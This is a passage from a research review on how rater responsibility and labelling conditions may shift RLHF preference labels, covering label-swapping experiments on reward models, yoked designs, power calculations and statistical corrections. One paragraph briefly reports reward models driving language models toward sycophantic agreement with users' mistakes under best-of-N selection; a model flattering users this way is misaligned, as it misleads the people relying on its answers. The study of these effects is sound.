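Shared working conditions can also reduce the information in a set of labels. Suppose 1,000 people each supply one label, in groups of 200 whose members' judgements have a correlation of 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that these labels would contain only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The figure of 0.1 is only illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF labellers. If everyone in a group answered to the same supervisor, they might agree because they all had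 the same reason to be cautious, so high agreement would not rule out a shift in their labels.

### Why near-ties are most exposed

The same shift in score changes more labels when two replies have similar scores, because the logistic function is steepest at 0.5, where raters are evenly divided. In the cough example, a shift of 0.6 lowers the direct reply's probability of winning from 0.60 to 0.45. If the direct reply had started three points ahead, the same shift would lower its probability only from 0.95 to 0.92.

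Feeling responsible reverses a rater's choice only if it shifts their preference by more than the original lead. A reply that gives the wrong date for a battle will probably still lose, however responsible the rater feels. Even in a nearly tied pair, the winner won't change if both replies are equally cautious and only the weight given to caution shifts.

Raters are also most likely to construct their preferences on close pairs, where ordinary disagreement is likely to be common too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, which would make a shift in the same labels harder to notice.

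### From scores to behaviour

A change of a few tenths of a point in the reward model's scores can have a large effect on the language model trained with it. In theory, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(d/λ), where d is the difference between the two replies' learned scores and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

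Suppose a chatbot initially gives the direct and cautious replies equally often, and λ is 0.1. It would give the direct reply about 98% of the time if trained on the unshifted labels, about 73% if trained on the equal mixture, and about 12% if trained on only the shifted labels. The raters' preferences for the direct reply varied only between 45% and 60%. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and a stronger penalty would reduce the effect.

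Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted effect of training pressure with a simpler method, best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As predicted, larger values of N produced more sycophantic replies on prompts where the reward model favoured agreeing with the user's mistake, and fewer on prompts where it favoured correcting the mistake.

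Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that carefully constructed small biases in people's judgements can cause arbitrarily large errors in the rewards inferred from their behaviour. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour. Their experiments used control tasks, not preference labels for text.

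### Deliberately swapped labels

In another experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. He used Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 training pairs and swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a randomly chosen share of them. He then trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). These swaps were separate from the ones participants saw in his choice-blindness experiment. The results show how sensitive reward models are to wrong labels, but they don't measure how many labels responsibility changes.

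Wu measured the reward signal as how much higher, on average, a model scored the preferred reply than the rejected one across 8,552 test pairs with their original labels. He estimated that swapping 16.3% of the training labels would halve this margin for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% would halve it for the larger one. The second estimate depends heavily on the curve he fitted, because he tested no rates between 30% and 50%. The larger model may still be more robust to swapped labels, but two models are too few to establish that size is the reason.

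Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply a higher score, changed much less. For the smaller model, the results were:

| Training labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 percentage points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 percentage points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 percentage points | 43.7% |

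The Bradley-Terry model helps explain why accuracy held up. Suppose 75% of raters prefer one reply and Wu swaps 30% of the labels. The reply's share falls to 60%, and its learned lead falls from about 1.10 to 0.41 points. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, and that hasn't changed. Random swaps can't reverse a well-measured preference until they affect more than half of the labels.

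A responsibility effect could reverse a majority preference by changing far fewer labels than random swaps would need to, because it changes labels in one direction. In the cough example, 60 of every 100 raters originally preferred the direct reply. If 15 of those 60 switched to the cautious reply, the direct reply's share would fall to 45% and it would lose. If Wu swapped a random 15% of all the labels instead, nine would move to the cautious reply and six to the direct reply, which would still lead with 57%.

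A developer might also find a responsibility effect harder to spot than Wu's swaps. Wu tested his models on labels he had not swapped, but a developer's test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels. If both sets contain the same shift, learning it will make a model look more accurate.

Wu also swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping labels on the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping them on the close pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. In the smaller model, the preferred reply changed in 23% of test pairs after the swaps on clear pairs and in 40% after the swaps on close ones.

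This is a little surprising, since a wrong label on a clear pair contradicts stronger evidence. Wu attributes it to close pairs having a disproportionate effect on what a reward model learns. The result makes errors on close pairs more worrying, but Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while a responsibility effect would probably change only some of them, as in the cough example.

Finally, Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether damaged reward models choose worse replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest from groups of up to 64. Wu then scored the selected replies with a reward model trained on the original labels. When that same model made the selections, the average score rose by 0.335 points. When a model trained with 50% of labels swapped made them, the improvement was effectively zero. The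 damaged model did no better than random selection, although its own scores for the replies it selected kept rising as it had more to choose from.

Wu's judge was trained on noisy labels, and nobody checked whether people agreed with its scores. The test therefore shows that wrong labels moved the selections away from what the original reward model preferred, which is weaker evidence that users would have found the replies worse. Also, the improvement disappeared completely only after half the labels were swapped, which removes all information about which reply people preferred. A consistent preference for caution would leave the reward model with plenty of information, and best-of-N selection would then favor increasingly cautious replies.

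## How the effect is measured

A yoked design, a method from research on consumer choice, can measure how much responsibility shifts preference labels for AI outputs. Each evaluator judges exactly the outputs that a matched chooser selected, so differences between the outputs cannot explain a difference between the two groups' labels. Adapting the method to chatbot replies takes some care, because choosers and evaluators usually differ in more than responsibility.

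### A yoked experiment

The experiment would use many pairs of replies like the two about the cough:

1. Researchers collect requests that other people wrote, each with two replies, and randomly assign raters to three groups.
2. Choosers read both replies, select the better one and score it from 1 to 7.
3. Each evaluator sees the same pairs as one matched chooser, with that chooser's selections highlighted, and reads that another person selected them. She scores each highlighted reply and says which of the two is better.
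4. A third group sees the same screens and answers the same questions, but nobody tells them who selected the highlighted replies.

The third group shows where a difference between choosers and evaluators comes from. Suppose choosers give the selected replies an average of 5.6, evaluators give them 5.0 and the third group gives them 5.3. Making the selection seems to have raised scores by 0.3 points, and knowing that another person made it seems to have lowered them by 0.3. With only the first two groups, researchers would see a gap of 0.6 but could not tell how much each effect contributed. People in the third group may make their own guesses about the highlighting, so the researchers should ask them at the end who they thought had made the selections.

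*The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (Madan et al., 2020) points out a flaw in yoked designs, which is that choosers receive something they prefer, while the people matched with them may not. Suppose half of all raters prefer the direct reply and half the cautious one, and everyone gives 6 to the reply they prefer and 4 to the other. Choosers will always give their selections a 6. Their matched evaluators share their taste only half the time, so the evaluators' scores will average 5. The one-point gap looks like an effect of choosing, even though choosing changed nobody's opinion.

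One remedy, similar to the control for the free-choice artefact, is to have the evaluators also choose between the replies for themselves after scoring them. The researchers then compare each chooser only with evaluators who picked the same reply. In the example, both groups would average 6. The remedy is imperfect because some evaluators may pick a reply just because they saw it highlighted.

Another remedy is to prevent raters' tastes from affecting which reply they score. Madan et al. describe experiments in which either the participant or a computer makes a trivial choice, such as which colour of ball stands for more money. Similarly, a rater could press one of two blank buttons to reveal the reply she will score, while a computer presses the button for other raters. Both groups would then get, on average, the same mix of replies they like and dislike. But this version could underestimate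 the effect, because raters may not feel very responsible for pressing a blank button, and choosing may change liking only when the choice seems to express a preference.

The flaw affects scores for the selected reply, but not the share of raters who think the direct reply is better, because random assignment gives each group a similar mix of tastes and everyone labels every pair they see. However, evaluators who defer to the highlighting will move their group's share towards the choosers' share, which makes a real difference look smaller.

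### Varying one component at a time

The basic experiment varies only who made the selection. To study answerability and consequences as well, researchers can switch each component on or off independently, which produces eight groups:

| Component | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The rater selects a reply | Another person has selected it |
| Answerability | Before reading, she learns that a doctor will ask her to explain some of her labels | She learns that her labels are anonymous and nobody will ask about them |
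| Consequences | Her labels help decide which reply the person who asked will receive | Her labels are for practice and affect nobody |

All the requests come from strangers, so ownership stays the same. The timing of the answerability message matters, because people who learn only afterwards that they must explain a judgement tend to defend it. The messages should also be true, so a doctor should actually question some of the raters, and some replies should actually reach the people who asked.

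Researchers measure the effect of answerability by comparing the four groups that expect questions with the four that do not. Both sets contain the same combinations of selection and consequences, so neither of those can explain a difference between the sets. They can also test whether one component changes another's effect. For example, expecting questions from a doctor might make choosers much more cautious but have little effect on evaluators.

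These instructions may not change how responsible people feel. Madan et al. report that people who performed identical actions in a laboratory disagreed about how many choices they had made, and some who saw only one option thought they had a choice. The researchers should therefore ask raters, on a scale from 1 to 7, how responsible they felt for the selection, how strongly they expected to have to explain it, and how much they thought it would affect anyone. Each instruction should mainly change the answer to its own question. If expecting a doctor's questions also makes raters feel that they made the selection, the experiment has not separated the two components.

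Raters should finish labelling before they answer questions that check whether an instruction worked, because the questions could make them think about responsibility. The analysis should include raters whose answers suggest that an instruction failed. They may differ from the rest in conscientiousness or attention, and removing them would undo the random assignment.

Some consumer research has tested felt responsibility as an explanation. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) used interviews and three laboratory studies to examine real and hypothetical decisions, made by either parents or physicians, to end an infant's life support. It concluded that feeling personally responsible for the decision caused more negative emotions. A labeller's choice is far less serious, so an instruction that has an effect in such a study may have no noticeable effect in a labelling task.

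### Choosing the pairs and the question

The choice of pairs could determine whether the experiment finds an effect. In *When Choosing Is Not Deciding*, Botti and McGill (2006) compared people who chose an option with people who were given the same option. Choosing made people more satisfied with good outcomes and more dissatisfied with bad ones, but only when the options were easy to tell apart. They tested whether people were crediting themselves for good results and blaming themselves for bad ones.

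Botti et al. found a similar reversal. Choosers were more satisfied than non-choosers when the alternatives were attractive, but less satisfied when the alternatives were unattractive. If choosing raised scores by 0.4 points for good replies and lowered them by 0.4 for poor ones, an experiment with equal numbers of both would find an average effect of zero.

These studies measured satisfaction with consumer choices, not labels on AI replies. If the pattern carries over, the most useful pairs would contain replies of similar quality but clearly different content, like the direct and cautious replies about the cough. The researchers should include pairs of good replies and pairs of poor ones, and analyse the two kinds of pairs separately.

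Researchers also need to decide what to ask labelers. Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022) review an experiment in *Choice freedom* in which choosing made people more satisfied when the experimenters presented the decision as a matter of pleasure, but not when they presented it as practical. The reviewers attribute the difference to practical choices being more about getting the right answer than expressing a taste. "Which reply do you like more?" might therefore produce a larger effect than "Which reply follows the guidelines better?", so every group should answer the same question.

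### Comparing two replies or scoring one

In ordinary labelling, choosers compare two replies while evaluators score one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how closely labels from these two formats agree. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible replies, from Anthropic's preference data, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data.

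The 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, labelled the same material in both formats at different times. In one format they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both replies and either picked the better one, saying whether it was a little or much better, or picked neither. Two people labelled each instance.

The researchers converted the separate scores into preferences by checking which reply scored higher. These preferences matched the same person's direct comparisons 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, the person had no preference in one format but picked a reply in the other. In the remaining 12%, the person preferred one reply in one format and the other reply in the other format. The correlation between the strengths of preference in the two formats was 0.55.

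Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparing is easier and more reliable than scoring, which is the assumption that usually leads developers to prefer pairwise labels. Agreement between annotators was 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators also disagreed about largely different instances in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets of highly disputed instances was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

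Some of the mismatch was probably ordinary inconsistency. No annotator labelled twice in the same format, but the small repeat-labelling study described earlier suggests that many answers would have changed even if they had. The annotators' role stayed the same, so responsibility cannot explain the mismatch. If a developer finds that choosers' comparisons disagree with evaluators' single scores, the change of format alone could account for the disagreement.

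The yoked experiment avoids this problem by showing both replies to every group and asking for the same kinds of label. To measure the effect of the missing alternative, researchers could add evaluators who see only the selected reply, as evaluators ordinarily do. Suppose these evaluators give an average rating of 4.8, compared with 5.0 for evaluators who see both replies and 5.6 for choosers. Not seeing the alternative would then account for 0.2 points of the 0.8-point gap between choosers and evaluators who see only the selected reply.

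Raters may read the replies differently even if they are all shown both. Madan et al. argue that choosing makes people look for differences between the options, whereas someone who evaluates without choosing might barely glance at the rejected reply. Researchers could ask every rater to note one difference between the replies before labelling them. This would make the groups more comparable, but also less like real labellers.

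### A regression for the label

Average scores can show that choosers and evaluators differ, but not which qualities of a reply they judge differently. A regression can estimate this. For rater i and reply j, a simple version is:

score = α + βCᵢ + γfⱼ + δ(Cᵢ × fⱼ) + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here C is 1 for choosers and 0 for evaluators, and f is the amount of caution in the reply, measured from the average. The constant α is evaluators' typical score for a reply of average caution. The other terms have the following meanings:

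| Term | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| β, condition | How much higher choosers score a reply of average caution than evaluators do |
| γ, output feature | How much evaluators reward each extra unit of caution |
| δ, interaction | How much more choosers reward each extra unit of caution than evaluators do |
| u, rater | How generous this rater is in general |
| v, item | How good this reply is for reasons other than its caution |
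| ε, residual | What the other terms leave unexplained |

For pairwise labels, α, β and u cancel, as any shift that is equal for both replies does, and the Bradley-Terry model gives:

P(a preferred to b) = σ((γ + δC)(f(a) − f(b)) + v(a) − v(b))

Pairwise labels therefore cannot be used to estimate β, but a reward model trained on pairs would not learn β either. It would learn δ, so δ is the most important number in the experiment. In the cough example, where responsibility is assumed to add 0.6 to the weight on caution, δ would be 0.6.

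The rater and item terms help prevent false confidence. Without an item term, a difference produced entirely by a few unusual replies could look like a general effect. Raters also differ in how much they value caution, and this variation does not cancel out in a comparison. The regression should therefore give each rater a separate weight on f, so that 20 labels from one very cautious person do not count as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

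Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used similar regressions in *PluriHarms* to study how harmful people consider various prompts. Each of 100 people rated the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while personal traits such as education and experience of online toxicity explained about 2%. Some traits also changed the weight people gave to particular features, but these interactions were small. Although people rated prompts rather than AI outputs, the results suggest that an interaction like δ could be much harder to detect than a difference between replies.

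People in that study were not randomly assigned their traits, so a trait's coefficient could reflect something else about the people who had it. In the yoked experiment, researchers assign responsibility at random, which makes δ much better evidence of cause and effect. They should name in advance the features they will test. Li and colleagues started with 64 prompt features. If responsibility had no effect, testing its interaction with each of them would produce about three significant results on average at the 5% level.

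### How many raters the experiment needs

Suppose 60% of evaluators' labels favour the direct reply and 55% of choosers' labels do. Researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. If all the labels are independent, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

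The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The difference between the groups is squared, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many labels.

Labels from the same person are not independent. To correct for this, researchers can multiply n by the Kish design effect, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to raters who share working conditions:

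design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels from each rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group now needs about 2,980 labels, or roughly 150 raters. A different correlation or workload changes the answer considerably:

| Labels per rater | Correlation | Labels needed per group | Raters needed per group |
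|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2,980 | 150 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 4,440 | 222 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 9,100 | 91 |

Asking each person for 100 labels instead of 20 triples the total number of labels but means only 59 fewer raters per group. If the correlation is 0.05, the experiment needs at least 77 raters however many labels each one gives, because with fewer it would depend too heavily on individual tastes. The 0.05 is an assumption, so the researchers should run a pilot study to estimate the real correlation.

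The three-group experiment would need about 450 raters. The eight-group version could test each component with about 300, since each component would be present for half of the raters and absent for the rest. Testing whether one component changes another's effect by five percentage points would take about four times as many raters.

The researchers should also randomise which reply appears first, and show each evaluator the replies in the same order as her matched chooser saw them. In the lottery experiment described earlier, screen position alone shifted choices by almost as much as the small difference expected here.

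### Tests of consistency

A developer who cannot run a new experiment might look for signs of unstable preferences in existing labels. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests for this:

- **Repetition.** The same person judges the same item again later. Large changes suggest that she had no real preference, particularly if the item is trivial.
- **Equivalent wording.** She judges two versions of an item that differ only in phrasing. A change suggests that she constructed her preference from the wording.
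- **Order.** She sees the same two replies in the opposite order. A change suggests that their position influenced her, perhaps because she was not reading carefully.
- **Measurement invariance.** Researchers check whether different groups of people understand the question in the same way. One person may think "helpful" means informative, while another thinks it means comforting.

For the first three tests, consistency is the share of items on which a rater's two answers match. Ghafouri and colleagues count answers within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as a match. Testing measurement invariance requires other methods, such as interviewing raters or checking whether people from different groups who usually judge alike answer a particular item differently.

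One paper applied the repetition test to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies. In 683 cases, someone had rated nearly identical material twice, and in 136 of these (20%) the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In the paper's robustness check, which included far more pairs, the rate was about 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified the 44 cases based on their own reading of each one. They judged that 25 showed no real preference and 14 showed a constructed one, and they attributed most of the others to confusion about the task.

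The wording test was tried on harm ratings that Li and colleagues had collected. For three pairs of prompts considered equivalent, 71% of the differences between a person's two ratings were 15 points or less, and 17% were more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. But the average ratings for those two requests also differed by 15 points, so many people may have seen a real difference in meaning. A single researcher had decided which prompts were equivalent.

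In a separate analysis of the same ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. They reported that using this measure to filter out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which simulated panels of five raters. Using only the more consistent raters changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it for 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, 17 would be about 11%, and the two counts combined would be 28, or 18.7%.

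This measure may also count careful raters as inconsistent. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to very harmful. A rater who distinguishes mild from serious privacy violations will give more varied scores within that theme than one who gives every privacy question a high score. That could partly explain why the "consistent" raters judged the prompts to be more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

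### Why a consistent label may still be shifted

Responsibility could affect a labeller's choices even if she scored perfectly on the first three tests. Suppose choosing always makes her slightly more cautious. She would pick the cautious reply about the cough today and next week, even if the wording changed or the replies were in the opposite order. An evaluator might favour the direct reply just as consistently. Both would pass because neither changes roles during the tests.

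*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it captures what it is supposed to. Annotators can agree without their labels being valid, because they may all have misunderstood the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid label.

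To detect a responsibility effect, researchers need to check whether labels shift in a particular direction when the rater's role changes. Failing the consistency tests does not show such an effect, because a rater who changes her mind at random can also fail them, even though her errors may favour neither reply.

The tests are more useful if researchers vary the raters' role. To test measurement invariance, they could compare choosers with evaluators and check whether "better" means the same thing to both groups. In the repetition test, some raters could choose in one session and evaluate in the next, while others keep the same role. If, for example, 30% of labels change among raters who keep their role and 38% among those who switch, switching would account for about eight of those 38 percentage points. The researchers would then check whether the additional changes mostly favour cautious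 replies or cancel out.

This version needs fewer people because each rater serves as her own comparison, but her first role could influence her second. Training an AI had a lasting effect in the ultimatum game experiments, and a rater may also remember which reply she picked. Half of the raters who switch roles should therefore choose first, and the other half should evaluate first.

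## How the effect is corrected

A yoked experiment can show that choosers and evaluators label replies differently, but it cannot show which group's labels a developer should use. Suppose choosers prefer the direct reply about the cough 45% of the time and evaluators prefer it 60% of the time. Before correcting the labels, the developer has to decide which group's preferences the chatbot should learn. That depends on the target frame, which is the labelling situation whose judgements the developer wants the model to reproduce.

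A developer can change the task, adjust the labels statistically, or replace the raters with AI judges. The experiments described below tested these remedies on related biases, not on responsibility itself. Only those in *Aligning to Illusions* used preference labels for chatbot replies.

### Choosing the target frame

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence and exercising authority. Each role implies a different standard for deciding between choosers' and evaluators' labels, though Coyne doesn't discuss these two groups.

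Annotators who extend the designers' judgement apply the company's views to cases its staff have no time to consider. The right label is the one the designers would have given, and the designers can overrule any other. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If a company wants its chatbot to send people to a doctor, a supervised annotator who picks the cautious reply for fear of criticism has still given the right label.

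Annotators who supply evidence tell the designers something they don't already know. If the evidence is about a fact, such as whether the direct reply lists the right warning signs, the better label is the more accurate one, whoever gives it. The evidence may also be about what a group of people want. If the developer wants to know which reply people with coughs prefer, the choices of request owners are the natural standard, and an outsider's fear of criticism introduces error.

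Annotators exercise authority when they settle a question that reasonable people disagree about, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. Their decision counts because they represent the public and the developer has agreed to respect it, even if the developer would have decided differently. Knowing that a label will affect other people is part of this job, so a correction that removed the effect of that knowledge would defeat its purpose.

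Coyne also suggests how to word questions for each role. Adapted to the cough, they might look like this:

| Purpose of the labels | Possible question | Standard for a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Which reply best fits company policy? | Labels from the designers |
| Supply evidence about facts | Given what you know, which reply gives sounder medical advice? | Verdicts from doctors |
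| Supply evidence about preferences | Which reply would most people with this cough want? | Choices by request owners |
| Exercise authority | As a representative of the public, how should a chatbot answer such questions? | The considered votes of a representative group |

One label can't reliably serve all these purposes. OpenAI told its labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks this left them unsure whether to apply company policy, their own understanding or community standards. He recommends collecting a separate label for each quality. For the cough, doctors could judge the advice while the company's staff judge the tone. This costs more, and the developer must still decide how much each quality should count.

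### Choices or written instructions

A developer who wants to reproduce users' preferences could ask users to describe their preferences instead of collecting labels. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared these approaches by having 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions. Both copies predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs.

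The AI copy given the person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with 71% for the copy given the written instructions (p < 0.001). An AI with no information about the person predicted 65% correctly. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions if they came from the more difficult questions.

People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, another copy of Claude using only those instructions predicted 73% of the new choices, which was not significantly different from the result using the choices themselves. Choices worked better than written instructions for 46% of participants, worse for 28%, and equally well for the rest.

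The test favoured choices in one respect, because Ellis and Huang scored the predictions against later choices of the same kind. If they had asked people how satisfied they were with what an AI had chosen for them, the instructions might have done better. The study also didn't compare choosers with evaluators. It supports collecting choices when the target frame is choosing, but doesn't show that a chooser's label is closer to some true preference.

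Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. They could let either copy choose for them. When one copy was more accurate for a participant, the participant picked it 56% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Asking labellers whether they feel more like themselves when choosing or evaluating may therefore be a poor way to select a target frame.

### Changing the task

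If a developer needs scores and choices, raters can score both replies before choosing, so that the choice cannot affect the scores. This follows the logic of the control groups in the free-choice experiments, although those experiments used art prints and similar items. Scoring first could create a different problem, because a rater who has given the direct reply a 6 and the cautious reply a 5 may feel bound to choose the direct one.

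One person could select a reply and another could score the replies. This prevents a rater from defending her own selection, but it roughly doubles the reading, and one of the two may not know what the author of the request meant. If the first person cautiously picked the reply she thought was easier to defend, having someone else do the scoring doesn't correct that choice.

Another option is to hide who selected a reply. An evaluator could score selected and rejected replies unlabeled and in random order, so that she could not defer to the selector or look for faults in a stranger's choice. The closest human evidence is the holiday experiment, in which ratings rose for destinations people thought they had chosen, but not for those a computer had chosen. It shows that beliefs about the selector can matter, but the researchers did not test hiding the selector as a remedy.

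Hiding who selected a reply can also remove useful information. If a doctor selected the direct reply, an evaluator without medical training has good reason to trust it more. Raters who made the choice themselves are harder to blind because they may remember what they picked. A developer could wait several days before asking them for a score, but this slows labelling and some raters will not return.

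Raters could also set their criteria before seeing the replies. Otherwise, someone who likes the direct reply can decide afterwards that directness was the criterion. Wu recommends methods that require explicit criteria before a commitment, but did not test them in the experiments reported with that recommendation. However, the lottery study suggests that people may write down criteria that are easy to express and leave out others that affect their choices.

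Writing down criteria could itself introduce a new responsibility effect. In the experiment on money, barbecue grills and shopping vouchers, students were less likely to make the conventional choice after considering how to defend each option. A developer should therefore compare labels collected with and without written criteria before assuming that the criteria make the labels more neutral.

### Steering labels through displays, training and wording

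Researchers have tested changes to displayed information, training and question wording more directly, though not as ways to correct the effect of responsibility. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested ways to make people's labels fit the formula that a reward-learning algorithm assumes. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules first, so the researchers knew what the paths were worth.

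The researchers steered some people towards judging a path by the points it had collected, and others towards judging it by the quality of its decisions. These standards can conflict. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may lead on points even though it has made a poor decision. The main results were:

| Change to the task | Standard encouraged | People in the changed group / control group | Effect on labels | Better learned rewards? |
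|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display a figure for each path | Points | 39 / 42 | Moved as intended (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Display a figure for each path | Decisions | 43 / 42 | Moved as intended (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people to apply a standard | Points | 10 / 10 | Moved as intended (p < 0.01) | No |
| Train people to apply a standard | Decisions | 10 / 10 | Moved as intended (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Ask "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points | 9 / 9 | Small intended shift (p < 0.05) | Yes |
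| Ask "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Decisions | 9 / 9 | No significant shift | Yes |

The last column is a visual comparison of how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour, not a significance test. The statistical tests on the labels compared individual labels, although each person supplied many of them. With only nine or ten people in a group, a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results, so the small p-values probably overstate the certainty.

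Displaying the figures worked well, but the researchers could calculate them only because they knew the true rewards. No equivalent figure exists for the two replies about the cough. Training is more practical, but it can tire people. In one test, participants learned a standard in the delivery game and then applied it in a new game about a spaceship. Training people to count points still shifted their labels towards that standard, but training them to judge decisions had no significant effect. Those taught to judge decisions also reported more difficulty concentrating than those taught to count points.

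Changing the question is easy, but it may have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked some people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get them to consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. The question moved labels significantly towards judging decisions, but not significantly towards the intended standard.

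These experiments used sequences of actions, not chatbot replies. The differences between these standards reportedly largely disappear when a model is trained on single replies, as most language models are. The experiments also didn't vary who had selected a path. The results therefore support testing the wording of a labelling question, but they don't show which wording would reduce a responsibility effect.

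A developer could ask people who are labeling replies to someone else's question about a cough, "Which reply would you want if this were your own cough?" This might bring their labels closer to those of people judging replies to their own questions, but they still wouldn't know whether the person with the cough has a fever or has already seen a doctor.

### Adjusting the labels statistically

A developer who cannot change the task can record how each label was collected. The record should include whether the rater selected the reply, wrote the request, expected to explain the label, and thought the label would affect anyone. This information is easy to store but difficult to reconstruct later.

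The reward model can then include the labelling situation. If choosing changes the weight that raters give to caution, the Bradley-Terry model becomes:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + δC[f(a) − f(b)])

As in the regression for the yoked experiment, C is 1 for choosers and 0 for evaluators, f is the amount of caution in a reply, and δ is the extra weight that choosers give it. The term r is the score a reply would have if evaluators judged it. A constant for choosers would cancel out, so the adjustment has to let the weight on particular features depend on the rater's role.

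In the cough example, the adjusted model can reproduce both the evaluators' 0.4-point lead for the direct reply and the choosers' 0.2-point lead for the cautious one, instead of learning a compromise. The developer then trains the chatbot with r alone for the evaluators' frame, or with r + δf for the choosers' frame.

The rater's role may affect features other than caution, and developers may not know which ones to include. A large reward model could instead receive the role as an input alongside the request and reply. The developer would set this input to the target frame when training the chatbot with the model. But if choosers mostly labelled medical questions and evaluators mostly programming questions, the model could learn a difference between topics as if it were a difference between roles.

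To separate them, the developer needs some pairs that both groups have labelled, with raters assigned to roles at random. Suppose the groups label many pairs like the two cough replies, and the direct reply wins 60% of the evaluators' labels and 45% of the choosers'. The estimated shift is the difference between the log odds:

log(0.60/0.40) − log(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.6

Suppose only choosers have labelled another pair with the same difference in caution, and the direct reply won 30% of the time. The log odds of it winning are log(0.30/0.70), or about −0.85. Adding 0.6 gives −0.25, which corresponds to a 44% win rate. The correction predicts that evaluators would still prefer the cautious reply, but by a smaller margin.

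With 500 independent labels from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.6 would run from about 0.35 to 0.85. If the true shift were only 0.1, a correction based on so few labels would typically add more error than it removed. Correcting a small shift therefore requires a large calibration set, and the developer has to pay for labels that mostly repeat judgements on the same pairs.

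Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, made a similar adjustment for a related bias. They recorded whether a language model could see its earlier answer to a question when it answered again. A visible answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they adjusted for this when measuring the effect of advice. A more detailed regression fitted to factual questions also closely predicted the model's confidence on maths problems. This suggests that an adjustment can sometimes carry over to new material, but the study concerned factual answers from a language model, not people's preferences.

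### Why corrections for random noise fail

Many methods for handling bad labels assume that errors are random. In a simple version, each label has the same probability, ε, of being reversed. If people really prefer a reply with probability p, the share of labels that favour it is:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

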